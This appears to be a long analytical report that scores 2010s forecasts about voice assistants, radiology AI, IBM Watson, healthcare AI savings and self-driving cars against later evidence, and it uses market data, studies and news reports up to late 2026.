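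The British forecast depended mainly on people changing how they shopped. Spending was to rise by a factor of 17.5, through a fivefold rise in ownership and a 3.5-fold rise in what the average home with a speaker spent through it. Ownership did rise almost fourfold, but if owners had kept spending at their 2017 rate, the total would have reached about £0.8 billion, less than a quarter of the forecast.

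OC&C's forecast has to be scored against an outside estimate because Amazon, which sold most of the speakers, has the sales records. In August 2021 Juniper forecast that voice assistants would handle $19.4 billion of transactions in 2023, as Voicebot reported in *Voice Assistant Transactions Will Reach $19.4B by 2023* (2021). That is less than half of the $40 billion OC&C had expected from speakers in two countries, even though Juniper's estimate covered the whole world, included phones and applied to a later year. Juniper's estimate was itself a forecast, and some experts disputed the company's findings, according to VentureBeat (2021). OC&C's $40 billion was wrong, with a ratio error of at least 2, and probably much more, if Juniper's estimate was anywhere near right.

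Juniper itself had been far more optimistic. In February 2019, just too late for the tally, it forecast that voice commerce would pass $80 billion a year by 2023. Digital TV News' *Digital Voice Assistants in use to triple to 8 billion by 2023* shows that this total included money transfers and digital goods, which Juniper expected to make up most of it. Voicebot calculated in *Juniper Forecasts $80 Billion in Voice Commerce in 2023* (2019) that the forecast came to only $10 a year per assistant, but Juniper counted a phone with three assistants as three, so the amount per device would be higher. Two and a half years after this forecast, Juniper's new figure for 2023 was a quarter as large, though the two forecasts may not cover the same kinds of payment.

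### What people did with their speakers

OC&C did have evidence that people would shop this way. In its December 2017 survey of 1,500 speaker owners, 44% said they had bought something through the device in the past year. But that figure includes people who did so only once. In a survey of ordinary use reported by Morris (2018), 70% of owners played music, 64% asked for the weather and 53% asked general questions, but only 17% ordered food.

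Amazon's numbers also suggest light use. Alexa handled roughly a billion requests a week in 2018, most of them for music or the weather, according to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?*. PhoneArena's *Today's 2.5 billion voice assistants could grow to 8 billion* reports that Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa by early 2019. That comes to about ten requests per device per week, or somewhat more per active device if many were unused.

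Owners stayed interested in their speakers. In the NPR and Edison surveys, the average number of different kinds of task that owners gave their speakers in a typical week rose from 7.5 in 2017 to 12.4 in 2022, and the share of voice assistant users who spoke to one daily rose from 46% in 2019 to 57% in 2022. Ownership and frequency of use seemed consistent with the forecasts, but people mostly asked for things that cost nothing.

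Shopping by voice is difficult because products are hard to compare by ear. A shopper can glance over ten kettles on a screen, compare the pictures and prices, and go back to the third. Listening to ten descriptions would take minutes, and few people would remember the third. Wadhwa and Salkever (2017), in *Alexa! Give Us Back Our Freedom!*, pointed out that spoken results are usually limited to two or three options. They worried that Amazon would choose which olive oil went into the basket, and they assumed that the world was "surely moving from text to voice". But the short list of options also gave shoppers a reason to keep using screens.

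Voice shopping works better when the buyer doesn't need to choose, as with a repeat order of dog food. OC&C observed in 2018 that people mainly used voice to buy single, cheap items such as groceries, and that 85% were inclined to accept the product Amazon recommended. It would take a very large number of such purchases to reach $40 billion in sales. For more expensive items, people want to see a picture or read reviews. Meike Escherich, who co-wrote Juniper's 2021 report, expected shoppers to explore a product by voice and then complete the purchase on a device with a screen. A shop would probably record that as an ordinary online sale.

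Amazon priced its speakers on the assumption that people would buy things through them. An Ars Technica story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon Alexa Is a 'Colossal Failure,' On Pace To Lose $10 Billion*, reported that Amazon sold most Echo devices at cost and planned to make money when people used them. Amazon earned little or nothing when someone played a song or set a timer, so selling more speakers did not stop the losses.

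Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. Futurism notes that the business also includes Kindle readers, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, so the loss attributable to Alexa is unknown. A former senior employee told the *Journal*, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." In November 2022, Amazon was about to lay off roughly 10,000 people, with the largest share in the devices division (Fortune, 2022).

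### A bet on voice interfaces

Analysts could publish these forecasts without anyone betting against them. In 2018 *AI Magazine* began a column that asked researchers to bet against each other. In the first wager, Chris Welty, one of the column's three organisers, bet against Lora Aroyo on whether voice interfaces would become the standard way to use computers.

A bet has an advantage over a conference prediction because both sides must accept the wording before they know who will win. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker wrote in 2021 that each of their published bets took several months to write. The bettors had to turn opinions into statements that "could verifiably go one way or the other", and some changed their positions in the process. A competent opponent would have rejected a phrase like "facilitate 40 percent of mobile interactions" and asked what counted as an interaction and who would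 count them.

The organisers proposed settling bets by the proportion of papers at major AI conferences that supported each side. This gives a definite answer from a source that neither bettor controls, but it measures what researchers think. A survey of users would better test a claim about how people use computers. The 2021 column mentions the voice bet without announcing a winner, so the bet counts as neither a hit nor a miss in the tally. Later evidence favours whoever doubted that voice would take over quickly. *Building Voice-Enabled Apps is Easier Than You May Think*, an undated letter from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, is enthusiastic about speech but notes that people still control most desktop and web applications with a keyboard and mouse.

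Few researchers wanted to take part in the betting. The first column also invited anyone to bet against ten predictions by Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, and three years later nobody had. The organisers suspected that an even chance of being publicly wrong put people off. Gartner's analysts also risk being publicly wrong when they publish their predictions every October, but they word them much more vaguely.

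### Assistants built on language models

Since late 2022, chatbots built on large language models have given people a much more capable kind of assistant. In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The most common use was searching for information, at 42%.

Crook (2026), in *Voice is the Gateway Drug to Next-Gen AI*, quotes an investor's December 2025 forecast that the text box would disappear as the main interface for AI applications by 2026, and notes that it was still there in August. Crook works for an investment firm and is optimistic about voice, but gives a useful account of what has improved since the voice products of 2018. Computers could already turn speech into text well enough then, and they can now make use of the rambling, half-corrected way people talk.

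Amazon rebuilt Alexa in the same way. Alexa+ costs $20 a month or comes with a Prime subscription, and Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) described it as the company's attempt to make the assistant profitable. Amazon has since announced that American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend over 40% more per order than those who do not (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026). People who place large orders may be more likely to use the assistant, so the comparison does not show that Alexa increased spending.

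Smart speaker ownership has grown little in Edison's survey, staying between 34% and 36% from 2022 to 2025 and reaching 39% in January 2026. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6% fall in worldwide shipments this year, partly because people can use assistants on their phones and tablets instead. Parks Associates, a research firm, puts ownership at half of American households with internet access, but its figure includes smart displays. Forrester's forecast of 51% has roughly come true by the Parks measure, up to four years late, but not by Edison's.

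Gartner's forecasts about use still have not come true. Half of American adults do not use chatbots, so even if every chatbot counts as a smart agent, the other half would have to do about four fifths of their phone activity through one to reach the forecast 40%. Screenless browsing looks no closer, since chatbots usually show their answers on a screen. The joke about spouses would also be wrong for most people today, since only 16% of adults use chatbots several times a day or more.

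### Credit for coming true late by another route

Some of these forecasts may still come true. People may one day use an assistant for 40% of what they do on their phones, but if that happens because of a technology that nobody at Gartner's 2015 conference had seen, it is unclear whether Gartner would deserve credit.

A forecast that comes true late counts as a miss in the hit rate. Without that rule, a forecast would in effect have no deadline and could never fail. A late success is also of little use to a business that planned around the forecast date. A retailer that rewrote its catalogue for smart speakers in 2018, expecting the sales by 2022, would have wasted most of the money. Its spoken descriptions will not help much if customers now type questions to a chatbot and look at product photographs in the answers.

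Forecasts that got only the direction right arguably deserve some credit, because they could still be useful. Another retailer might have concluded only that customers would someday describe what they wanted in their own words and let software find it. It could sensibly have responded by keeping accurate, detailed product data, which would have helped with either technology. But forecasts deserve little credit for predicting what nearly everyone expected, and in 2017 it took no special insight to say that people would talk to computers more.

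A forecast deserves more credit if it correctly identifies the obstacle, as Gartner's did in its sales release of October 2016. Gartner explained that turning speech into text had matured, and that the remaining difficulty was to work out what the speaker meant and give a meaningful reply. That is very close to Crook's account of what changed. Gartner added that by 2020 a conversation in ordinary language "could be delivered that satisfies users". ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so the forecast was about two years early, though the word "could" would have made it hard to prove wrong. It was a good forecast of capability, and better than anything Gartner said that month about how people would behave once they had the technology.

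## Scoring the forecasts about medical AI

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. Hinton had led the University of Toronto team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, so he was better qualified than most to judge image recognition. *Is the singularity near*, a page on an MRI website, quotes him most fully. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years because it would get a lot more experience, and added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

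According to the podcast Data Skeptic, the event was a conference on machine learning and the market for intelligence. Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, shared the stage and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time.

### What Hinton got right and wrong

Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. That advice makes sense only if hospitals were going to need far fewer radiologists, a forecast Hinton left unstated. The five-year mark after the conference fell in November 2021 and the ten-year mark in November 2026. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* had chosen the later date for testing the claim.

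Whether deep learning came to outperform radiologists depends on the task. On the most generous reading, the forecast required only a program that beat them at finding one disease in a test, and researchers built one within about a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By September 2025, several companies had programs that did the same for hundreds of diseases, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology. Clearance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program that assists a doctor only has to match products already on sale.

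But Hinton compared AI with radiologists, who have to deal with whatever appears on the next scan. Most of the programs Mousa describes look for a single finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the programs but a minority of the scans.

On this stricter reading, the forecast was clearly wrong in 2021. It also looks wrong in November 2026, though AI is improving so fast that evidence from 2025 can't fully settle whether it is. Wu reported in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (September 2026) that some systems could draft a preliminary interpretation, but still expected radiologists to need enough skill to recognise the systems' mistakes.

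The best trials have tested programs working alongside radiologists. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, software sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist instead of two read most of them. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the group with AI and did 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that AI can save labour in one kind of screening, but at least one radiologist still read every woman's images.

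| Part of Hinton's remark | November 2021 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: better at finding one disease in a test | Came true | Came true |
| Capability: better at reading the full range of scans | Wrong | Wrong, on the evidence so far |
| Labour: far fewer radiologists needed | Wrong | Wrong |
| Advice: stop training radiologists | Poor advice | Poor advice |

The tally uses the stricter reading because Hinton named a profession, not a disease. It counts one miss for the AI researchers. It leaves out the labour forecast because Hinton never stated it.

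Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had misjudged the timeline by about a factor of three. Tripling his five-year forecast would move the deadline to about 2031, so even Hinton does not seem to think that ten years was long enough.

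His explanation is a fair reading of the sentence about deep learning, which can easily refer to images alone, but it doesn't justify his confidence. If "completely obvious" means 95% likely, the miss at five years gives a Brier score of 0.90 for that forecast, compared with 0.25 for a guess of 50%. The explanation doesn't justify the advice either, because a program that only analyses images might leave most of a radiologist's job in place.

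Gans defends Hinton on similar lines. The prediction about diagnosis was within Hinton's expertise, and AI has affected radiology more than most other fields, though only for a narrow set of uses. The prescription depended on many things that Hinton did not study. For their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors studied what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep "in the short and medium term". These included choosing the image, interpreting the program's output and sometimes overriding it. The list has held up well, but it can't be scored because it gives no date and leaves open whether radiologists or some other specialists would fill the roles.

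### The market for radiologists

Hinton gave no number, so the most generous test of the labour forecast is whether the United States had fewer radiologists, or less demand for them, by the deadline. It had about 10% more radiologists than ten years earlier, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been advertised for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

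Pay rose too. Mousa puts the average radiologist's income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third in those years, so the real gain was closer to a tenth. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a newer figure of $571,000, up 9% from the year before. These numbers rule out the collapse that Hinton's advice assumed, but we can't tell from them how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI. Wider health insurance coverage and an ageing population would have raised demand anyway.

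Some of the commentary on this anniversary uses weaker evidence. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's remark with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. The shortage may show that demand for scans is high, but Hinton made no forecast about technologists, who operate the scanners.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists can be judged by what would have happened if hospitals had followed it. Radiologists in the United States train for five or six years after medical school, so new trainees in 2017 would have qualified from about 2022. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists, or five classes of roughly a thousand each, when radiology jobs are already hard to fill. One doctor who was in college in 2016 and ignored the advice wrote about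 it in The New Republic. By October 2024, that doctor was in the second year of specialist training in radiology, a job Hinton had expected to be obsolete.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer doctor and health policy commentator, shared Hinton's expectation. In 2017 he said that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025). His forecast cannot be scored because it had no date.

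### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

A study that followed staff radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The number of scans also kept rising, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

As a rough calculation, suppose that AI had halved the time needed to read each image, and that the other 64% of radiologists' work grew by 25%, in line with the caseload. Hospitals would then have needed 1.25 × (0.64 + 0.18) = 1.025 times as much of radiologists' time as before, or slightly more. Even a program that did all of the reading, as Hinton described, would have reduced the time needed by about a fifth over those years (1.25 × 0.64 = 0.8).

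The result depends heavily on the 36%. A commenter on Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read images. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. For someone who only reads, halving the time per image would cut the work by more than a third despite the larger caseload. These radiologists have more to fear from a good program than the hospital staff in the 2012 study do.

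Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year, the change made radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Mousa found that no radiologists lost their jobs. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors ordered more when results took a day and a half instead of three days. Better scanners also contributed to the increase. It is unclear how far AI has since increased demand for scans in the same way.

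Programs also often do worse outside the tests. Their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, which may use different scanners or record their results differently. Of the 2024 programs whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to train programs on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, the cases doctors already find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

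Doctors may also use a program badly. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of the doctors with prompts seemed to assume that a film without any was clear of cancer. That software was far cruder than today's, and the two groups contained different people, but similar programs also did poorly in ordinary clinics. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics, the seven clinics that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

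American doctors bought the software anyway, partly because Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to pay for its use in 2001. Radiologists got $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of the country's mammograms. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

Payment rules now discourage replacing radiologists with AI. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Insurers are also wary, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". The FDA demands much more of programs that work without a doctor. IDx-DR, which checks eye photographs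 for diabetic damage, is one of the few that have passed. It must reject poor-quality images, and its maker agrees to pay for certain mistakes.

Some people think these rules are the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Katz and argues against his view, but a company that sells software to radiologists wrote it. The forum commenter who set the date of November 2026 would have made an exception for legal requirements, so Katz's view, if correct, would partly vindicate Hinton.

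Rules cannot be the whole explanation, though. No rule stops radiologists from using AI to get through twice as many scans before signing the reports, and if most had done so, hospitals might have needed fewer radiologists. But Mousa cites an estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun using it in radiology, 19% reported a high degree of success.

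One reason, according to Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), is that programs for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check for false detections. The tools that clearly save time do smaller jobs. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* describes one at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, and Chang's company says its software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves almost an hour per shift. Radiologists also use AI to decide which scans to read first and to improve image quality, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

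Gans finds it reassuring for other workers that radiologists have kept their jobs, which looked so exposed to AI. The reader who commented on Mousa's article was less sure, because no rule requires a licensed person to sign off on the work of software developers, for example.

### IBM's promises for Watson

IBM also promised that Watson would combine patients' records with medical research to suggest cancer treatments. In October 2013, IBM and MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Houston, announced that the centre would use Watson in its campaign to end cancer, beginning with leukaemia. The announcement came a few months too early to be included in the tally, and it set no date for ending cancer.

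Auditors from the University of Texas System, which owns MD Anderson, reviewed the project three years later. The centre had spent about $62 million on it, including $39 million paid to IBM, and doctors were not using the system to treat patients. Nobody had updated the Watson project to work with MD Anderson's new electronic records system. The auditors examined contracts and spending and said they were not judging the science, so their report shows that the deployment failed but not whether Watson's advice would have been good.

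IBM also sold another product, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, helped to train it. In 2017 IBM expected it to cover, by the end of that year, the types of cancer that make up about 80% of the world's cases. IBM could meet this target by adding cancers to the product, whether or not the advice improved. The forecast cannot be scored, because IBM also decided when the software had enough information about a cancer to count it as covered.

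In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson. The system had been trained on a small number of invented patients and the preferences of a few specialists, though many people had assumed it was learning from real patients' records.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Press reports put the price at a little over $1 billion, and IBM had spent about $4 billion buying the companies that made up much of the division. The sale is better evidence about IBM's business than about medicine, since many of the assets were databases and imaging software that had little to do with the Watson system that won a quiz show. But IBM's promises failed if they are read as a forecast that cancer doctors would come to rely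 on Watson.

### Forecasts of revenue and savings

In 2016 IDC forecast that AI revenue from healthcare would grow by more than 69% a year until 2020, faster than in any other industry, as CIO Dive reported. Its forecast for all industries together was $47 billion. IDC also expected diagnosis and treatment systems to be among the main areas of business spending on AI in 2017, according to Axios.

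Growth of 69% a year would multiply revenue by about eight in four years. The forecast can't be scored under the tally's rules, because IDC both defined the category and measured it, but other firms' figures allow a rough check. In its 2017 report *Artificial Intelligence*, Accenture expected the health AI market to grow from $600 million in 2014 to $6.6 billion in 2021, or about 40% a year. At that rate, revenue would have been about $1.2 billion in 2016. From there, it would have reached $9.7 billion by 2020 at IDC's growth rate but only $4.7 billion at Accenture's, so if the two firms meant the same market, at least one of them was badly wrong.

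Accenture's market forecast may have been quite accurate. For 2021, the research firm MarketsandMarkets put the market at $6.9 billion, which would make the ratio error 0.96, while Grand View Research put it at $10.4 billion, for a ratio error of 0.63. The forecast passes on the first estimate and is too low on the second, so its score depends on whose definition of "AI in healthcare" a scorer prefers. IDC's rate looks too high on either estimate, though by less than a factor of two.

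The report also contradicts itself on timing. It says the market will grow more than tenfold "in just the next five years", but its own figures show an elevenfold rise over the seven years from 2014. Five years of 40% annual growth would multiply the market by only 5.4. *Where Artificial Intelligence Will Pay Off Most in Health Care* (Leaf, 2017) repeated the forecast with the correct dates.

Accenture's best-known forecast concerned savings. It said that AI applications "can potentially create $150 billion in annual savings" for American healthcare by 2026. The total came from ten applications:

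| Application | Yearly value by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Robot-assisted surgery (orthopaedic only) | $40 billion |
| Virtual nursing assistants | $20 billion |
| Help with administrative work | $18 billion |
| Fraud detection | $17 billion |
| Fewer dosage errors | $16 billion |
| Connected machines | $14 billion |
| Finding participants for clinical trials | $13 billion |
| Preliminary diagnosis | $5 billion |
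| Automated image diagnosis | $3 billion |
| Cybersecurity | $2 billion |

Automated image diagnosis, the subject of much argument about radiologists, made up 2% of the total. The largest item was robots that guide a surgeon's instruments, which many people would not think of as AI. Accenture said it had consulted experts and analysed market trends and clinical studies, but it published no calculation that would let a reader check any of the ten figures.

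The word "potentially" makes the forecast impossible to score. If AI saves $20 billion in 2026, Accenture can say that the potential was there but hospitals did not use it. Others changed the claim when they repeated it. Miliard, in *Accenture*, wrote that AI was well on its way to saving $150 billion over the next ten years, which averages $15 billion a year instead of $150 billion. Harvard Business School Publishing's *10 Promising AI Applications in HealthCare* (2018) changed the figure to "up to $150 billion" a year, which any smaller saving would also satisfy.

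Without the word "potentially", the forecast would probably be wrong. In 2023, economists and McKinsey consultants estimated that wider use of AI could save American healthcare $200 billion to $360 billion a year within five years, so they thought most of the savings were still to come. Total healthcare spending can't show whether AI has saved $150 billion a year. It has kept rising past $5 trillion a year, and the saving would be about 3% of that, small enough for rising prices and an older population to hide it.

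### What medical AI could do by late 2026

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that tested a much broader skill than spotting pneumonia. The benchmark's website, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, explains how it works. The program under test gets a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program with the full text of the case supplies the answers, making up realistic results for tests the case doesn't include. A "judge" program then scores the diagnosis against the correct one on a five-point scale and counts a 4 or 5 as correct.

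Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of medical experts working together on each case and revises its working diagnosis as results come in, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It was right in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

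The results for physicians with references address a complaint about an earlier version of the study. In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, over four times the physicians' rate. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the study tested only 21 physicians, all generalists, and barred them from using textbooks or consulting colleagues. Judging by the new figures, references add 14 percentage points to the physicians' score and close less than a quarter of the gap. The study still did not include specialist teams, although a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call in a specialist.

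Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real patients' records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model emergency cases at three stages, from first assessment to hospital admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as o1 and recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so the result probably understates what late-2026 models can do.

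These studies support the forecast that computers would become good at diagnosis. They also suggest that IBM's idea of a machine that reasons through a patient's records was sensible, though it came about a decade early and depended on language models that IBM did not have. They do not show that IBM was right about cancer treatment, because Microsoft's benchmark scores only the diagnosis and the cost of tests.

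The MAI-DxO results provide little evidence about Hinton's forecast on medical images, because the system works from the text of a case. When it orders a scan, it receives a written finding, which in a real case usually comes from a radiologist. A hospital using such a system might order more or fewer scans, but someone or something would still have to read them.

The savings forecasts also remain untested. Microsoft found that the tests its system ordered cost less than those doctors ordered, but it estimated these costs in a simulation. Accenture had also attributed only $5 billion of its forecast $150 billion in savings to preliminary diagnosis. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO with doctors on real patients at Beth Israel, but has not given a start date.

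## Scoring the forecasts about self-driving cars

Forecasters in the mid-2010s used "self-driving" for anything from a car that changed lanes by itself on a motorway to a taxi with nobody inside. Whether a forecast counts as correct therefore depends on how much of the driving the car had to do and how much help it was allowed.

### The levels of driving automation

The usual way to describe this is a scale from 0 to 5 that the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) publishes.

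| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns the driver or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within limits, such as one city or dry weather | Nothing, within those limits |
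| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Most executives who promised self-driving cars meant level 3 or 4, according to the market research firm Emerj, but few of them gave a number. Even a number could mislead, because more than one scale was in use. Google's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee used the American road safety regulator's older scale, from 2013, on which level 4 meant "fully autonomous".

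### Driverless taxis by late 2026

Level 4 cars reached the public as taxis. Waymo opened a driverless service to everyone in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The service grew slowly at first, then went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

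*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counted 13 American areas with a Waymo service. A month earlier, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) had counted 15 and put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars. The cars are unevenly spread, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco and a few dozen in Denver, according to Bloomberg estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026).

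Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. That is roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change too often for data from past miles to establish how safe today's cars are.

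We can also learn little about freeways from these figures, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways this year. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them. It had done the same in May after similar incidents.

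Waymo's American rivals are far behind. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a big city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that GM suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in vehicles with no steering wheel.

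Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. That October, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year. A month later he said it would double. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reports that Tesla's taxis still had an employee on board or in a car following behind as of the summer of 2026. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide carry paying passengers in cars with no driver.

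### Do remote staff make a car less than driverless?

Brooks does not accept that Waymo's taxis are driverless. He counts three groups of people who help them: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. He understands Level 4 to mean a car that operates without this help. Reimer likewise calls Waymo's service "highly automated" instead of autonomous.

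The counterargument is that remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. Brooks himself says their help differs from a driver putting hands back on the wheel. A remote worker might pick a point on the road for the car to head towards, and the car works out how to get there, steers and brakes.

How often the cars need help also matters. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed they needed it every few miles. Data from California's regulator, reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), suggest that they need it much less often. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September 2026, which is about once every 200 miles and about four times per hundred rides. The true number may be higher, since the count covers stops and could leave out help given to moving cars.

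If each stop took five minutes of a remote worker's time and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, Waymo needed one hour of remote help for every 165 hours of driving. Both assumptions are guesses, but even at 20 minutes a stop the ratio would be about one to 40. An ordinary taxi needs a driver the whole time, so on these numbers remote staff take away little of the saving that made driverless taxis attractive. Empty running may matter more, because nearly 48% of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no passenger aboard.

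Averages don't show how much the cars depend on people when something unusual happens. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They could treat these as stop signs, but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service.

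When driverless cars "arrived" depends on which of these definitions a scorer chooses:

| Definition of driverless | First met |
|---|---|
| A trip on public roads with no driver in the car | October 2015, when a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google test car with no steering wheel or pedals |
| Anyone can hail a car with nobody in it, and remote staff may advise | October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
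| The same, without remote advice | Not by December 2026 |
| No limits on place or weather (level 5) | Not by December 2026 |

The tally uses the second definition unless the forecaster gave another. Few forecasters of the time mentioned remote staff, and most described a car that takes people where they want to go without a driver, which fits the second definition. This definition is also generous to the optimists, so their misses can't be blamed on overly strict scoring.

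### Ten million cars or 180,000

Two analyst forecasts for 2020 differed by a factor of about 56 because they used different definitions of a self-driving car. Business Insider's research service expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, expected 180,000 to have been shipped worldwide, according to a December 2014 post on the blog TransportGooru.

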